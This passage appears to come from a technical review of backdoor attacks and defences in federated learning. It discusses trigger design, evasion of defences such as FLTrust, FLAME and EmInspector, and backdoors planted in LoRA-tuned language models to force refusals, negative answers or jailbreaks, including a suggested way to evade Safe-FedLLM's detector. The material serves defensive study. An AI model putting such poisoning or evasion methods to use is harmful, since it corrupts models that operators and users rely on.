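The backdoor grew slowly. With half the clients malicious, the ASR was still rising when the experiment ended, from 27.31% after 40 rounds to 31.27% after 50. Main-task accuracy was 97.1%, half a percentage point lower than without an attack.

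Clients send only the last layer here, so FLTrust compares only last layers, which makes this an indirect test of the last-layer signal. The signal was clear when half the clients ran the backdoor attack, with an average trust score of 0.43 for honest clients and 0.16 for malicious ones. FLTrust never excluded any clients, but it cut the malicious clients' combined weight from 50% to 27%. It also rescales every update to the same length, which probably explains why the ASR fell by much more than the weight did.

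This gap can arise because a model that already classifies most clean examples correctly gets a much shorter step from them than from poisoned ones. The earlier calculation, in which a client with a poison rate of 20% had a cosine of 0.97 to the clean step, assumed that both kinds of examples produce equally long steps. If the clean step is a tenth as long as the poisoned one, the cosine falls to $0.08/\sqrt{0.08^2+0.2^2}$, or about 0.37.

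The test favoured FLTrust in some ways. The server's 1,000 trusted sketches came from the same distribution as the test sketches, and the attackers did not scale their updates or adapt to the defence. Even so, FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not stop it. With half the clients malicious, the ASR rose from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds. Each result comes from a single run.

### Why freezing slows a backdoor

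An attacker who trains the whole network can change both the last layer's weight rows and the shift that the trigger causes in the features. If the feature extractor is frozen, the attacker can change only the rows, because the shift comes from earlier training that never included the trigger.

In the earlier example with cats and dogs, a yellow sticker raised one feature by 1, and a weight of 8 on that feature was enough to change the prediction from cat to dog. If a frozen extractor raised the feature by only 0.1, the weight would have to be 80 for the same effect. Training would also be slower. A plain gradient step changes the weight in proportion to the feature, and the score changes by the weight change times the feature, so each step would have a hundredth of the effect. The clients in *Federated Art Chase* used Adam, which takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the gradient,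 so the slowdown would be closer to tenfold.

The results fit this explanation. When all ten clients were malicious, no honest client was weakening the backdoor, yet the ASR took 38 rounds to reach 50%. Label flipping passed 50% in round 6, presumably because the extractor already had strong features for circles. But the backdoor was also harder to learn because most of each malicious client's sketches were still clean and correctly labelled. The experiment also didn't include a backdoor run with a trainable extractor, so it doesn't measure how much of the delay came from freezing.

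Slow learning should help a detector, because the bias gradient for the target class fades only as the model learns the backdoor. At a poison rate of 20%, the gradient starts at about −0.2. If the model gives the target class a probability of only 0.3 on triggered inputs after 50 rounds, the gradient is still about −0.14. In Bilgin's experiment, by contrast, the signal had disappeared by about round 7. A frozen extractor may therefore be the most favourable setting for last-layer detectors, but *Federated Art Chase* tests none of the outlier detectors that use this signal.

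### Triggers made from features the extractor already has

The attacker can't change a frozen extractor but can choose a trigger that the extractor responds to strongly. *Let's Focus* (Arazzi, Nocera and colleagues, 2024) studied this in federated transfer learning, where a server trains the extractor on public data and clients then train the classifier. With three of ten clients malicious, ordinary fixed patterns had an ASR between 4% and 19% on four image datasets. The paper's own triggers, which reproduced features of the target class and were placed over the part of the image that mattered most to the model, raised the ASR to between 72% and 91%.

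The attack depended heavily on the trigger's position. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 91% with the trigger over the main object, but 32% with a trigger designed the same way and placed in a corner.

It isn't clear how much of this success required a backdoor. On three of the four datasets, the ASR was about the same whether 10% or 50% of clients were malicious, and a single malicious client among 100 produced an ASR above 60% on all four. A trigger that covers the object with features of another class might fool a clean model too, and Arazzi and colleagues don't report how often it did. If most of the errors arose this way, no detector that examines updates could prevent them. The clients also trained classifiers with two or four layers, so the attackers could change more than the last layer.

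### Comparing embeddings when there are no classes

In self-supervised learning, clients train on unlabelled data. A common method makes two altered copies of each picture. It trains the network to give both copies similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a picture) and to give different pictures different embeddings. The network has no rows or biases for classes, so there is no label mixture to recover from the update. Someone later trains a classifier on top of the network, using a small set of labelled pictures.

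A backdoor in such a network has to be in the features. In *EmInspector* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients trained the network to give pictures with a trigger nearly the same embedding as a reference picture, such as one of a truck. A classifier built on this network then labels the triggered pictures as trucks. The malicious clients also kept the embeddings of ordinary pictures close to those of a clean model, so their updates differed little from honest ones. Poisoning the data alone had little effect, so the attacker had to control the training too.

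Their defence, EmInspector, relies on a side effect of this attack. Training towards one reference picture also draws the embeddings of ordinary pictures slightly towards the target class, which makes the malicious models unusually alike. The server needs some unlabelled pictures, 100 in the main tests. For each picture $x$, it runs every client's model $f_i$ and adds up the cosines between that client's embedding and all the others:

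$$d_i(x) = \sum_{j \ne i} \cos\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big)$$

A client gains a point if its total is at least as high as both the mean and the median for the round, and loses a point otherwise. After the last picture, the server removes every client with a positive score.

In an invented example, two of ten clients are malicious. The cosine similarity is 0.9 between the two malicious embeddings, 0.7 between a malicious and an honest one, and 0.6 between two honest ones. A malicious client's total similarity to the other nine is 0.9 + 8 × 0.7 = 6.5, and an honest client's is 7 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 = 5.6. The mean total across all ten clients is 5.78, so only the malicious clients gain a point.

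In the main tests, five of the 25 clients were malicious and the server sampled ten clients per round. On CIFAR-10, when all attackers used the same trigger, the ASR was 17.7% with EmInspector, compared with 13.0% before the attack. Seven other defences, including FoolsGold, FLAME and FLTrust, left it at 99% or higher. On CIFAR-100, EmInspector reduced the ASR to 0.2%, while the other defences left it between 87% and 100%. FLARE, which also examines features, did no better than the rest because it looks for outliers, and the malicious embeddings lay among the honest ones.

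| Malicious share, CIFAR-10 | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 35% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% |
| 20% | 100% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |

EmInspector therefore wrongly flags honest clients most often when there is no attack. The threshold is probably the reason, because almost half the clients can gain a point on any picture even if all of them are honest. When malicious clients are present, they take up the places above the threshold. Dropping 35% of honest clients lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

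When 10% of clients were malicious, each round included only about one of them on average, and EmInspector still detected them all. Unlike FoolsGold, it can detect a lone attacker whose embeddings are unusually close to those of honest clients.

Qian and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, which gave each malicious client either its own reference picture or its own clean model to imitate. Neither achieved an attack success rate above 15.5% on CIFAR-10. But the attacks didn't train the malicious models to disagree with each other on ordinary pictures as much as honest models do, which would be the most direct way to evade the defence.

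### Language models and adapters

A language model still has the usual kind of last layer, with one row of weights for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSight used this layer in its test on a small word predictor, where the backdoor had a single target word. A backdoor in a modern language model may instead make it refuse requests or write negative answers. Every token in such an answer is a training label, and many of those tokens also occur in honest clients' answers, so the poisoned labels are much less concentrated than with a single target word.

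The larger problem is that clients may not train the last layer at all. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a client freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds, with some constant scaling:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million parameters. If $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, together they have 262,144 parameters, or 1.6% as many. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes LoRA as the mainstream method for federated instruction tuning, in which clients train a language model to follow instructions. With LoRA, the clients exchange only these adapters with the server.

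False labels still influence the adapters, because training passes the errors back through the frozen last layer. The gradient that reaches the features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_r (p_r - y_r)\,a_r$$

This compresses the errors for tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand numbers, and each adapter then combines them with its own inputs. The server can no longer estimate the label mixture from ten biases, or from any list with one value per class.

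### Experiments on language models

The early experiments used much smaller models. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) tested backdoors in GPT-2 and in an older kind of recurrent network. The malicious clients put the backdoor only into the layers where it worked best, which in the recurrent network were the layers that process the input and the network's memory, not the output layer. The paper reports that the attack got past MultiKrum, norm clipping, light noise and FLAME, and that it lasted even longer in GPT-2. A last-layer detector would find little sign of poisoned training in such an update, especially if the attacker added a last layer from honest training.

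In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked three models with about seven billion parameters each. Ten clients took part in all 20 rounds, and up to four of them were malicious. On one model, Llama-2, the clients trained 16,777,216 adapter parameters. That number exactly matches adapters on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so the output layer probably had no adapter.

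The table gives the range of ASR on Llama-2 across five ways of planting the backdoor. A successful jailbreak attack makes the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

| Attacker's goal | Averaging, no trigger | Averaging, trigger | FLAME, trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers | 0–3% | 44–92% | 49–88% | 0% |
| Refusal | 0–1% | 40–91% | 39–89% | 0–18% |
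| Jailbreak | 40–47% | 43–57% | 37–55% | 1–21% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 37–51% | 67–74% | 73–80% | 37–46% |

The first two attacks clearly planted backdoors. The jailbreak attack mostly didn't, since the model answered harmful requests almost as often without the trigger. With FedGraph, the attack success rate for wrong sentiment labels stayed between 29% and 50% across the three models, although according to the abstract FedGraph consistently reduces it to below 10%. These models gave wrong labels about as often without the trigger, so many of the remaining errors may be ordinary ones.

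Like FoolsGold, FedGraph looks for attackers whose updates are too similar, but it compares the adapters. It links two clients if their updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, describes each client by three measures of its position in the resulting network, and removes clients whose measures don't fit the largest cluster. Against the negative-answers attack on Llama-2, it caught 95.5% of malicious clients and flagged 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME caught about 19% of malicious clients (the paper prints 15.9%, which doesn't match its five results) and flagged 50% of honest ones. Strong label skew made detection less reliable. With the strongest skew, FedGraph caught only 56% of malicious clients in one of the five attacks and flagged 15% of honest ones.

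The models may also have been broken. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would score 50,000. Chen and colleagues report 255,749 for plain averaging, 101,118 for FLAME and 353 for FedGraph. Either the training ruined the undefended models or something was wrong with the measurement, and an attack on a ruined model is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a working one.

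*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler attack without a trigger, in which malicious clients train on harmful answers. A pattern-matching test rated 91% of Llama-3.1's responses to harmful requests as safe when all clients were honest, but 52% when three of ten were malicious. FLAME and FoolsGold each raised this only to 53%, and MultiKrum to 60%. The best version of the paper's own defence raised it to 92%.

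Unlike a last-layer detector, that defence uses changes to the adapters in the first layer. It classifies them with a simple classifier trained beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. The classifier works only for the model whose updates it was trained on, and clients must all start their adapters from the same random values. Its precision also falls as the global model changes over the rounds.

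The best version avoids this decline by having each client train a second set of adapters, which the server uses only for detection. A malicious client could evade detection by training the second set on clean data and the first on harmful data. Tao and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation, but not this possible attack.

None of these three groups tested a detector designed for the last layer. FoolsGold comes closest because it normally compares the final layers of deep networks. But in the Llama-3.1 experiment, clients trained 3.41 million parameters, which matches the count for adapters on the attention matrices alone, so FoolsGold had no last-layer updates to compare. Its poor result doesn't show how a last-layer detector would perform if clients also trained the output layer.
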